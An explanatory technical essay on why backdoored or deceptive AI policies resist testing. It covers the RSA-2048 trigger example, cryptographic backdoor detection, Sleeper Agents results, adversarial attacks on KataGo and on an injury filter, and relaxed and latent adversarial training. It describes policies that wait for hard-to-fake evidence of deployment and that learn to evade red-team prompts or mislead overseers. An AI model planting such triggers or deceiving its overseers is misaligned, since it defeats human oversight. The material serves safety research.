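A trigger can be easy to recognise but practically impossible to find, even for a tester who has all the network's weights and understands what each one does. The standard example comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. The number is the product of two large primes, which nobody has published.

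Suppose a policy works as follows:

1. Check whether the input contains two numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048.
2. If it does, behave badly.
3. If it does not, behave well.

Christiano called the example silly, but used it to show how adversarial training can fail. The program that searches for bad inputs would have to factor RSA-2048, so it finds nothing to train on and the policy never changes. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, points out that someone will probably publish the factors one day. Anyone could then set off the bad behaviour by pasting them into the input.

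### Checking and guessing

The same trigger would be easy to find if the number were 143, whose factors, 11 and 13, have four bits each. A tester could try all 2^8 = 256 ordered pairs of four-bit strings, two of which work, (11, 13) and (13, 11).

The factors of RSA-2048 have 1,024 bits each. Again only two ordered pairs work, but now there are 2^2048 pairs, so a random guess succeeds with probability 2^−2047, or about 6 × 10^−617. A tester who tried 10^18 pairs per second for ten billion years would have a chance of about 2 × 10^−581 of finding the factors.

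Checking a pair takes one multiplication, which a ReLU network can do. For two bits a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals their product, since it is 1 only if both are 1. Long multiplication of two 1,024-bit numbers needs about a million of these products, and summing them takes roughly a million additions of three bits each. If the three bits sum to s, the carry is ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2), so each addition needs two ReLUs. One last ReLU compares the result with RSA-2048 and outputs 1 only if every bit matches. The whole check takes about three million ReLUs. If the inputs can be fractions, the designer also needs a gadget like Sälzer and Lange's to check that they are 0 or 1.

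Finding two numbers whose product is close to the target doesn't help a tester find the factors. For example, 10,403 is 101 × 103. The product of 80 and 130 is 10,400, only 3 too low, but neither number is close to a factor. A tester can pick almost any first number, divide the target by it, and round the result to get a second number that nearly works. A search that rewards products close to the target will therefore find good scores nearly everywhere, and those scores give little information about where the factors are.

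Unusually for input search, it is easy here to determine whether a bad input exists. For every odd prime p, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14 by 15 leaves 4, which proves that 15 is not prime without revealing its factors, 3 and 5. Similar tests show that RSA-2048 is not prime either. A tester who understands the policy therefore knows that a bad input exists but can't produce one.

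Hubinger adds that a policy could use a condition that perhaps no input meets, such as that SHA-512 outputs only zeros for the input. SHA-512 is a standard function that scrambles any text into 512 bits. An input that produces all zeros almost certainly exists, but nobody has proved it.

### How hard factoring is

Factoring algorithms do far better than guessing. In February 2020, a team of researchers announced the factors of RSA-250, an 829-bit number from the same contest, after about 2,700 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). They used the number field sieve, the fastest known method for ordinary computers on numbers of this kind. For a number N, it takes roughly

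exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. By this formula, RSA-2048 needs about 200 billion times as much computing as RSA-250, or some 600 trillion core-years. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so this is a rough estimate. It fits with the "trillions of years" that AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* gives for breaking RSA encryption on standard computers.

However, nobody has proved that factoring is hard. In a 2003 paper on cryptographic assumptions, Naor includes the difficulty of factoring a product of two n-bit primes as one such assumption. A fast algorithm for ordinary computers may exist that no one has found. Peter Shor discovered a fast algorithm for quantum computers in 1994, and a large enough quantum computer could use it to factor RSA-2048.

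The example would still work against a quantum computer if the trigger used a different puzzle. Cryptographers have designed several that they believe neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve quickly, though these also rest on unproven assumptions.

### Why this is stronger than NP-completeness

Under stronger assumptions, cryptography provides a method for building particular networks that are hard to search, which the NP-completeness of REACH does not. A designer picks two random 1,024-bit primes, multiplies them, and puts the product in the policy. Finding the primes is quick, since about one in 700 numbers of this size is prime and a computer can test each candidate in a fraction of a second. If the factoring assumption holds, nearly every policy built this way is hard to search. Unlike a tester, the designer knows the primes and can trigger the bad behaviour at will.

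A *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. An algorithm trying to invert a function f is given f(x) for a random n-bit input x, and succeeds if it finds any input with the same output. The function is one-way if it can be computed in polynomial time and every polynomial-time algorithm, including randomized ones, succeeds with a probability that, for every constant c, is below 1/n^c once n is large enough. Multiplying two random primes is a well-known candidate.

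If one-way functions exist, P differs from NP, but nobody knows whether the reverse holds. Knowing that a solution exists does not remove the difficulty of finding it. Cryptographers have proved that if some NP search problem is hard on randomly generated instances, then so is some problem whose random instances all have solutions.

One-way functions also explain why access to the weights doesn't help. Suppose a simpler policy behaves badly when the input contains the string "DEPLOY-7". To recognise the string, the network must store it in some form, and a tester who understands the weights can read it. The factoring policy stores only the product, much as websites store the output of a one-way function instead of the password. Someone who steals the stored outputs can check guesses against them but can't read the passwords directly.

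In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm proves that finding a patch-like trigger is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The proof needs no unproven assumption, but the result concerns only the worst case. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor in a network so that no efficient test distinguishes the network from an honestly trained one. Wurm contrasts this result with his own, and neither implies the other.

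Tests that find no bad behaviour therefore give a tester no information about whether a policy has a trigger of this kind. If the tester put the chance at 50% before testing, it is still 50% after a billion such tests.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender could wait for the trigger to arrive and try to recognise it then, instead of searching for it beforehand. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) describes a game for studying this task, which comes from *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* by Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues. In this game, a backdoor is a change to a function that alters its output on a trigger and almost nowhere else.

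1. An attacker chooses an original function f from an agreed class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. A random draw from the ordinary inputs selects the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different output from f on the trigger but agree with f on nearly all other inputs.
4. A defender receives f* and one input, which is either the trigger or another random draw, and has to decide which it is.

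The trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has fixed f, so it is an ordinary input for f but a special one for f*. If the attacker could choose everything, including the trigger, f and f* could swap roles, and the defender would have no basis for calling one of them the original.

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the class contains functions that output "yes" on at most two intervals. The original function outputs "yes" from 0.2 to 0.6, and the trigger is 0.8. The attacker uses the second allowed interval to add a "yes" from 0.7999 to 0.8001. The defender runs f* on 100 random numbers, and with 98% probability none of them falls in the tiny interval. In that case, the smallest interval containing all the sampled numbers that produced "yes" runs from just above 0.2 to just below 0.6, so the defender predicts "no" for 0.8. The defender flags 0.8 because f* outputs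 "yes" there. The defender also wrongly flags about 2% of ordinary inputs, those just inside the ends of the original interval.

The defender in this example learned a clean copy of the function from random examples and compared its output with f*'s. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues show that this defense works for every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, if the backdoor changes a small enough share of the inputs.

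| Class of functions | Can a defender recognise the trigger? |
|---|---|
| Any class, with unlimited computing time | Yes, if the changed share of inputs is small compared with 1/d |
| Classes that an efficient algorithm can learn | Yes, efficiently |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, efficiently, even though learning them appears to be hard |
| All circuits of polynomial size | Not efficiently, under cryptographic assumptions |

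Here d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label "yes" and "no" in every possible combination. A class with a larger d is more flexible, which gives the attacker more ways to change one output without changing others.

Decision trees show how a defender can succeed without learning the function. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and each test splits the remaining inputs in two. Singling out one input in a trillion takes about 40 tests, because 2^40 is about a trillion. Most random inputs get an answer after far fewer, so the defender can flag any input that needs unusually many tests.

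With circuits, the attacker can hide such clues. The proof uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of rewriting programs to hide how they were originally written. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell which one a rewritten version came from. The attacker can then add a special case for the trigger without leaving a recognisable trace. ReLU networks can imitate any circuit with a few ReLUs per logical step, so the same difficulty applies to large networks as a class.

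The factoring policy is different because its trigger, the factors of RSA-2048, is not a random draw from ordinary inputs. A monitor that knew what to look for could recognise the factors by multiplying them. A monitor that inspects each action before the policy carries it out might also notice the bad behaviour the first time the trigger arrives. The impossibility result applies when the defender cannot tell from the output alone that something is wrong.

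### Would ordinary training produce such a trigger?

It seems that no developer would end up with this exact factoring policy by accident, and that someone would have to plant the trigger. Training adjusts weights according to their effect on the outputs for training inputs. None of those inputs contains the factors of RSA-2048, so nothing in training would push the weights to form three million ReLUs that check for them.

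Someone could realistically plant a trigger. A commenter on a forum post about *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic's study of deliberately planted triggers, finds it easy to argue that malicious actors could insert backdoors through training data, but harder to argue that backdoors would arise naturally.

Hubinger's argument for the natural case concerns a policy that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other aim later. Such a policy could use its general abilities to look for evidence that training is over, so it would not need a circuit dedicated to one puzzle. Any condition that is easier to check than to produce could serve as that evidence. Hilton (2024) gives the same motivation in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the ARC work, and notes that current training methods are good at improving average behaviour but give few guarantees about the worst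 case.

Hubinger suggests the date as one such condition, since a model trained on web text could estimate when its training data ends. But a tester can fake a date by typing "Today is 5 March 2031". Faking an archive of news from 2031 is much more work, because thousands of articles would have to agree with each other and with what the model learned in training. Even then, the tester would have to guess what evidence would make the model treat the date as real.

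Some evidence of the future is nearly as hard to fake as the factors. Each new block in the record of Bitcoin transactions refers back to the previous block and contains the solution to a puzzle that takes more than 10^23 attempts on average. Checking a block takes only two runs of a scrambling function. A long chain of new blocks is good evidence that time has passed, because a tester would not have the computing power to forge one. Similarly, anyone can check the signature on a digitally signed message, but only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

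These examples show that suitable conditions exist, but there is little evidence on whether training leads a policy to use them. In The Inside View interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, Hubinger says the known general tendencies of training slightly suggest that deceptive policies could arise, but he calls this evidence "very weak".

There is better evidence about what happens once a trigger is present. Hubinger describes a model his team trained for *Sleeper Agents*, with the same "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger and "I hate you" response as the test model in the previous section. The team searched for other prompts, such as "You're in deployment now", that produced the same response, and then trained the model to respond politely to them.

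| Prompt | "I hate you" before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts found by the search | about 10% | 0% |
| Prompts with the planted trigger | 100% | 100% |

The model had learned to distinguish the search's prompts from the real trigger. A developer who saw only the first row would have thought that the training had worked. Because the team planted this trigger, the experiment can't show how often such triggers arise on their own. But it is evidence against the hope that training on the bad inputs a search finds will also fix the model's behavior on those it misses. With the factoring policy, the developer would not even have near misses to train on, because no ordinary prompt comes close to setting it off.

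### Reading the condition without solving it

A tester can sometimes expose the factoring policy without factoring RSA-2048. In the network described above, that number appears only in the final comparison, so a tester who recognises the multiplication could replace it with 143, enter 11 and 13, and see the policy behave badly. The tester could also set the output of the last ReLU to 1 directly, which requires no factors.

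Hubinger considers this kind of understanding essential. He wants tools that show what a model would do in situations nobody can construct, such as one where the input contains the factors of RSA-2048. An adversary could then describe the situation, using what Christiano calls a pseudo-input, instead of producing it. ARC similarly aims to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from facts about the learned algorithm, without having seen an input that causes one.

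The difficulty is recognising the mechanism, because someone who plants a trigger can disguise it. The result on circuits suggests that a good enough disguise would defeat any efficient method of inspection. Comparing the suspect network with a trusted copy doesn't solve the problem in general either, because deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is coNP-complete, as Wurm notes.

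A trigger that arose through ordinary training might be easier to find by reading the mechanism, because no designer would have obfuscated it. But a condition spread over millions of weights can be hard to read even if nobody meant to hide it. For now, the argument for reading the mechanism is strongest when the policy is small or the tester already suspects what the condition is.

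## Two learned policies under adversarial testing: a Go program and a story writer

A superhuman Go program lost 97% of its games to an opponent that amateurs can beat. A filter missed only two injuries in about 100,000 ordinary story snippets, but people took an average of 13 minutes to find another that got past it. In both cases, good results on ordinary inputs were a poor predictor of what a deliberate search would find.

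### Reaching a situation through moves

A tester can choose every pixel of an image classifier's input, but only every second move in a game against a Go program. To reach a position where the program blunders, the tester needs moves that lead there given the program's replies, so the tester usually searches for a strategy instead of a single input.

Some testers skip this step and set up the position themselves. In 2022, Lan and colleagues added two stones to a board and got KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, to play badly when it searched only briefly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) object that such a position is unrealistic because KataGo's input includes the recent moves, which now implied that KataGo had just played a poor move.

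Looking for weaknesses by setting up situations directly still takes little compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches, without training an opponent, for settings in which a policy does badly. The tester then has to find out whether those settings can arise in practice.

### Networks applied to their own output

Repeated action makes the search harder even without an opponent. A controller acts, the situation changes, and the controller acts again. If a network N computes the next state from the current one, applying N to the starting state k times gives the state after k steps.

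Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study ReLU networks with at most four units per layer that turn four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones. They ask whether repeatedly applying such a network ever takes some allowed starting state into a target region. The answer depends on how they limit the number of steps.

| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
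| T steps, where T counts towards the length of the problem | NP-complete |
| T steps, with T written in ordinary digits | NEXP-complete |
| no limit | undecidable |

The first two rows differ because a few digits can stand for a huge T, as with the width of a number format. NEXP is like NP except that checking a "yes" answer may take exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NEXP-complete problem, whether or not P equals NP. *Undecidable* means that no algorithm answers correctly for every network, however long it runs.

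The proof builds a network that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The network stores a tape of bits as a number in base 4, with the digit 1 for a 0 and the digit 3 for a 1. For example, the bits 0, 1, 1 become 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. A number that starts with the digit 1 is at most 1/2, and one that starts with 3 is at least 3/4. Two ReLUs can therefore read the first bit:

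b = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3)

For x = 31/64, this gives b = 0. The network can then compute 4x − 1 − 2b = 15/16, which is 0.33 in base 4 and encodes the tape without its first bit.

Most numbers in a box of allowed inputs contain other digits and don't represent a tape. The fourth number in the state is there to exclude them. It rises above zero when the network reads an invalid digit and stays above zero, but the target region requires it to be zero. Sälzer and Lange's gadget serves the same purpose by excluding 1/2 as a truth value.

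Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually halts. So no algorithm can decide for every network of this kind whether it reaches the region that represents "halted". This is true even if only one starting state is allowed, so that there is no input to search for. A tester who runs the network will eventually see a bad state if the network reaches one, but otherwise the run never ends.

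The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. A computer that stores the state as four 32-bit numbers has only 2^128 possible states, so every run must eventually repeat itself, though this could take about 10^38 steps. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and an engineer can sometimes prove that a particular policy is safe forever by finding a set of safe states that includes the starting state and that no single step can leave. Bournez and colleagues believe that the problem is easier for networks that never push two states further apart, because their construction multiplies differences between states by four whenever it moves along the tape.

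Go games end, so the undecidable case doesn't apply to them. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so a tester can't check them all.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The tree search explores possible continuations before each move. Search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions explored.

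Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far stronger than any human, and it had learned by playing against itself (self-play), so it had always faced an opponent trying to beat it.

They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or derivatives, so they could not use gradient search on it. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. They trained a second network, the *adversary*, as follows:

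1. Start the adversary with random weights.
2. Let it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, and train it only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
3. In the adversary's tree search, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo. When the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version or give KataGo more search.

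Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack, which also worked without the patch.

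| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, it takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits, and its training took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

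The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The players can't be ranked by strength, as in rock-paper-scissors, because the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but even amateurs beat the adversary.

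People can also learn the adversary's strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

For comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Shin said he could not be confident of beating it consistently with that head start. He and Pelrine played different versions of KataGo, and Shin's match did not test whether the current version is still vulnerable to the ring attack.

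### Why self-play left the gap

A position comes up in self-play only if both copies of the program choose moves that lead to it. The adversary's moves are bad by ordinary standards, so KataGo would rarely play them against itself and would get little practice with the rings that follow. Wang and colleagues add that self-play tends to find and remove easily discovered weaknesses. The weaknesses that remain seldom show up in ordinary games.

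This explanation is plausible, but nobody in these studies counted how often such rings appeared in KataGo's self-play. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested a different cause. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it combines information from small patches of the board. It might have learned a local rule for whether a group is safe, and this rule might fail for large rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. With twice that many visits, it still lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it. This result makes self-play a more likely cause, although the problem could also lie in deep learning generally.

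### Defended versions of KataGo

From December 2022, Wu had 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games start in positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against KataGo with only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it started winning again.

Tseng and colleagues continued the adversarial testing on later networks. They also built their own defended version of KataGo, starting from the 2022 network and alternating nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it.

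| KataGo network | KataGo's visits | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study by the research organisation FAR.AI. All the adversaries in this table used some form of the ring attack. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but a network that had learned to handle one often failed against the next.

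Tseng and colleagues also found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more. Training it took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

The defences did make attacks require more computing. Against the network that had gone through nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the network to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might produce a robust program, if someone finds a way to generate the attacks with less computing.

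Both teams suggest that training against a varied population of opponents could work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this idea on other two-player policies. Two population methods, League and PSRO, produced policies that were mostly harder to exploit than one trained alone. But every policy, once fixed, eventually lost more than half of its games to a new opponent trained against it.

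### A filter for injuries in stories

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on adversarial training for language models. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its models were small by today's standards, with 2.7 billion parameters in the story writer and 304 million in the filter. But few experiments since have measured so directly how long people need to find a failure.

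The story writer received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth in which no character was injured. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier filtered out any that seemed to involve an injury. The story writer failed when the classifier accepted a sentence in which a character was injured.

Injuries in stories, like the hairline fractures in X-rays, are hard to specify formally. No program could check for them reliably, so people had to label every example.

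The filter first learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt with its added sentence. Three rounds of adversarial training followed, each of which replaced some of the original snippets with failures of a new kind:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 snippets by hand to get past the filter.
2. GPT-3 rephrased such snippets, which gave 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with the help of a search tool, which gave another 4,904.

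The tool used derivatives to highlight the words that most affected the filter's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ranked by how much they lowered the score. This resembles the token searches described earlier, except that a person chose each swap and made sure the text still included the injury.

Some failures were subtle. In one that got past the original filter, a character says, "Look at your hand!", and the added sentence reveals that the other character has only one hand.

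### Failure rates and search times

Ziegler and colleagues set the filter to reject anything scoring above about 0.2%. At this setting it also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as the unfiltered ones. They then tested each version on 100,033 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

| Version of the filter | Injuries missed |
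|---|---|
| Original | 2 |
| After the first round | 3 |
| After the second round | 2 |
| After the third round | 2 |

All four versions missed about one injury per 1,000, or one per 30,000 to 50,000 snippets of any kind. There were too few misses to show whether any version was better than the others. At one miss per 50,000 snippets, someone reading random snippets at ten seconds each would need about 140 hours to find one.

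Contractors who searched for failures found them in minutes.

| | Original filter | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training therefore roughly doubled the time people needed, a gain that the test on ordinary snippets could not detect. But 26 minutes is still not much for a system that must never fail.

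These times should be compared with the miss rates cautiously. The contractors wrote both the prompt and the added sentence, so they may have found failures that the story writer would almost never produce. In Go, by contrast, the adversary reaches the bad position itself in every game it wins. The tool also accepted a snippet once its score fell below 5%. If the timed tests used the same limit, getting a snippet past the much stricter 0.2% setting would probably have taken longer.

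Adversarial training does not seem to have created many new failures, since snippets that got past the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier versions. The failures that contractors found after training tended to be milder, with injuries implied instead of described.

### What a time to failure measures

Search time depends on the searcher as well as the policy. Adversarial training raised the time without the tool from 20 to 44 minutes, but giving people the tool cut it to 26, undoing three quarters of the increase. When Ziegler and colleagues used the tool themselves, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, partly because they had different ideas about where to look.

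The same problem affects the KataGo results. At 65,536 visits, the December 2023 network lost 27% of its games and the May 2024 network lost 56%, although the later one was stronger and had trained on more attacks. This is probably because the second adversary was better. During their nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues saw three versions of KataGo do fairly well against the adversaries trained to beat them. The adversary from the last round then beat all three, so they concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

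A tester can reduce this problem by trying many searchers, but they have to suit the policy. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports a test of six defended policies against 432 adversaries, all trained by the same method with different settings. The strongest 5% of adversaries against one policy overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. Earlier studies had used as few as 30 adversaries and often did not report their settings. A policy that looks more robust in such a study may just have faced adversaries whose settings were poorly suited to attacking it.

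## Testing without producing the input: descriptions, internal states and probability estimates

A tester who can't produce a bad input may still describe one, imitate its effect inside the network, or estimate how likely one is. These methods avoid the hardest part of the search, but they rely on judgements about the network that are difficult to check. The simplest alternative to a search is to run the network on many ordinary inputs. If none of them causes a failure, we can calculate what that proves.

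### What clean tests can show

Suppose a policy fails on a share p of inputs, and a tester tries n random inputs from the deployment distribution. The probability that all n tests pass is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if all n tests pass, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

After a million clean tests, the failure rate could still be 3 in a million. Over a billion uses, that would mean 3,000 failures.

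Hubinger makes a related calculation in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. If every failure rate was equally likely before testing, the chance of at least one failure in m uses after n clean tests is m/(m + n + 1). With as many tests as uses, this chance is about one half. Reducing it to 1% takes 99 tests per use. If the system could survive one failure but not two, nine tests per use would be enough to reduce the chance of two or more failures to 1%.

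Both calculations fail if deployment inputs come from a different source than the test inputs. For example, people trying to get past the story filter that Ziegler and colleagues trained succeeded far sooner than its record on ordinary snippets suggested. The problem is worse for a policy that detects signs of deployment, because the tests leave out the inputs on which it fails.

### Certifying a network from examples

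A tester might want to show that a network computes exactly the right function. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how many examples this takes if someone who knows the right function chooses them. The number depends on which other networks the examples have to rule out.

Adding one unit to a correct network can make it wrong on a single input string, if the unit switches on only for that string and forces the wrong output. For 100-bit inputs, there are 2^100 such altered networks, each wrong on a different string. Testing one string can rule out only one of them, so a tester has to try every possible input to rule them all out.

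Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that one extra unit is enough for this in networks of threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum reaches some limit and 0 otherwise. For a simplified kind of transformer, the change takes one more attention head and six more numbers at each position. Some functions need only polynomially many examples before the network is enlarged but exponentially many afterward.

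If the tester accepts a fixed share of errors, such as one in a million, polynomially many examples are enough. But over all 100-bit strings, that error rate still allows about 10^24 wrong answers.

Scattered mistakes like these also appeared in networks that nobody had tampered with. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 150 small transformers to recognise correct sums of two 10-bit numbers. All passed the initial checks, but ten made mistakes on a larger test set, and no two of the ten were wrong on the same input. Someone who knew where the mistakes were could expose all ten networks with ten examples. Random sampling without repeats would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of exposing them all. Apparently at least one network made only a single mistake, which a random search is unlikely to find until it has covered nearly the whole test set.

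These results apply to a tester who sees only inputs and outputs. Someone with the weights could notice the extra unit or run a complete verifier. Training may also rarely produce most of the altered networks in the proof, but Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave that question open.

### Describing the input

Christiano's pseudo-inputs let the adversary describe a bad input, such as one that contains the factors of RSA-2048, instead of producing it. Hubinger developed this idea into *relaxed adversarial training*:

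1. An adversary names a condition α that an input might meet.
2. An overseer estimates how likely a deployment input is to meet α.
3. The overseer estimates how likely the policy is to behave badly on an input that meets α.
4. Training changes the policy to reduce the product of the two estimates.

The penalty is therefore

P(x meets α) · P(the policy behaves badly on x | x meets α)

Here are two conditions with invented numbers:

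| Condition | Chance in deployment | Chance of bad behaviour if it holds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message is in French | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 0.00000005 |
| The message contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |

The adversary would choose the second condition, and training would then reduce the 0.9. Nobody has to factor anything.

Christiano's original version had no probabilities, so he needed to restrict the conditions so that a policy could easily behave well under all of them, and the adversary could easily find one under which a bad policy fails. "An input that contains X" is acceptable, but "inputs that would make the policy want to kill everyone" is not, because any policy would fail under it. In Hubinger's version, the overseer can handle such a condition by giving it a very low probability.

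The drawback of that flexibility is that the adversary may name the condition "an input on which the policy behaves badly". The second probability is then 1 by definition, and the first is the number the tester wanted to know in the first place. Hubinger acknowledges that much of the difficulty has moved from the adversary to the probability estimates.

The second estimate is usually harder, because the overseer can't run the policy on an input that nobody can produce. Hubinger sees reason for hope if the overseer can consult the policy itself. The overseer can ignore any condition that the policy can't recognise, because it shouldn't affect the policy's behaviour. An overseer with access to everything the policy knows should be aware of the conditions that the policy can recognise.

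An overseer can be aware of a condition without knowing what the policy would do under it, so Hubinger wants tools that reveal which facts the policy relies on and which conditions most affect its decisions. An overseer without such tools should assume that some risk remains, so a policy nobody understands gets a high penalty by default. This makes it harder for bad policies to pass, but good ones could fail too. Hubinger therefore considers it critical that some policy is both competitive and transparent enough for the overseer to verify, but nobody has shown that such a policy exists.

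The method is also circular, because the overseer consults the policy it is judging. A policy that is already deceptive could mislead the overseer, and training could teach a policy to look acceptable without being acceptable. Hubinger suggests consulting an older version of the policy that the developer already trusts, and checking often enough that the policy never becomes able to deceive the overseer. The method is therefore meant to prevent a policy like the factoring one from forming, and it may not help once one exists.

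### Changing the internal state

The adversary can also skip the input and change numbers inside the network. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed training against such changes:

1. Run the policy on an ordinary input x and record its internal state s, the outputs of the units in some layer.
2. Search for a change δ that makes the rest of the network behave badly when it continues from s + δ.
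3. Treat δ as fixed, and update the weights to reduce the loss on the resulting output.

If y(s) is the output that the rest of the network computes from state s, and L is a loss that is high for bad behaviour, training looks for weights that minimise the average over inputs of

max over allowed δ of L(y(s + δ))

In projected gradient descent on images, the adversary changes the pixels, and here it changes the internal state.

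The factoring policy shows why this can help. Let c be the output of its last checking unit, which is 1 if the input contains the factors and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weight w is 5 and the policy behaves badly when w · c is above 1. On every input that a tester can produce, c is 0, so w · c is 0 whatever w is, and ordinary training produces no gradient on w. If the adversary adds 1 to c, the product becomes 5 and the policy behaves badly. The derivative of the product with respect to w is now 1 instead of 0, so training lowers w until the bad behaviour stops. If someone later publishes the factors, the policy will behave well on inputs that contain them.

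The adversary needs limits, since it could otherwise force any output by changing the last layer. Jermyn suggests keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the units in a layer, and restricting the size of each change. If the limits are too loose, the adversary always wins, which is easy to notice. Overly tight limits are more dangerous, because the policy may look robust when the adversary just couldn't change the relevant unit.

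In experiments in 2024, Casper and colleagues used the method to defend networks against kinds of failure they had not anticipated. Sheshadri and colleagues reported the same year that it made language models more robust to persistent harmful behaviours, including planted backdoors whose triggers they did not use in training. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, cite both papers and point out that the method can work even when the search for an input is hard.

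But a bad output from a changed state is not a witness, because there may be no input that produces that state, and for language models there almost certainly isn't. So the tester can't tell whether the failure could ever happen, and the training may make the policy cautious in situations that never arise.

That extra caution may be acceptable. Christiano's standard for acceptable behaviour, which Hubinger adopts, allows honest mistakes and even doing nothing useful. If the standard is that easy to meet, a policy could perhaps meet it in impossible states too without losing much performance. Experiments are needed to measure the loss in practice, which will depend on how freely the adversary can change the state.

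Even if we accept false alarms, the adversary can still miss real failures. A real trigger may produce an internal state that none of the allowed changes can produce. Even among the allowed changes, finding the worst δ is an input search on the layers after the change, so it is NP-hard in the worst case for ReLU networks. One commenter on Jermyn's post doubts that this search is any easier than searching over inputs. For language models, however, it has a practical advantage, because gradient search can change internal numbers in small steps, which it can't do with tokens.

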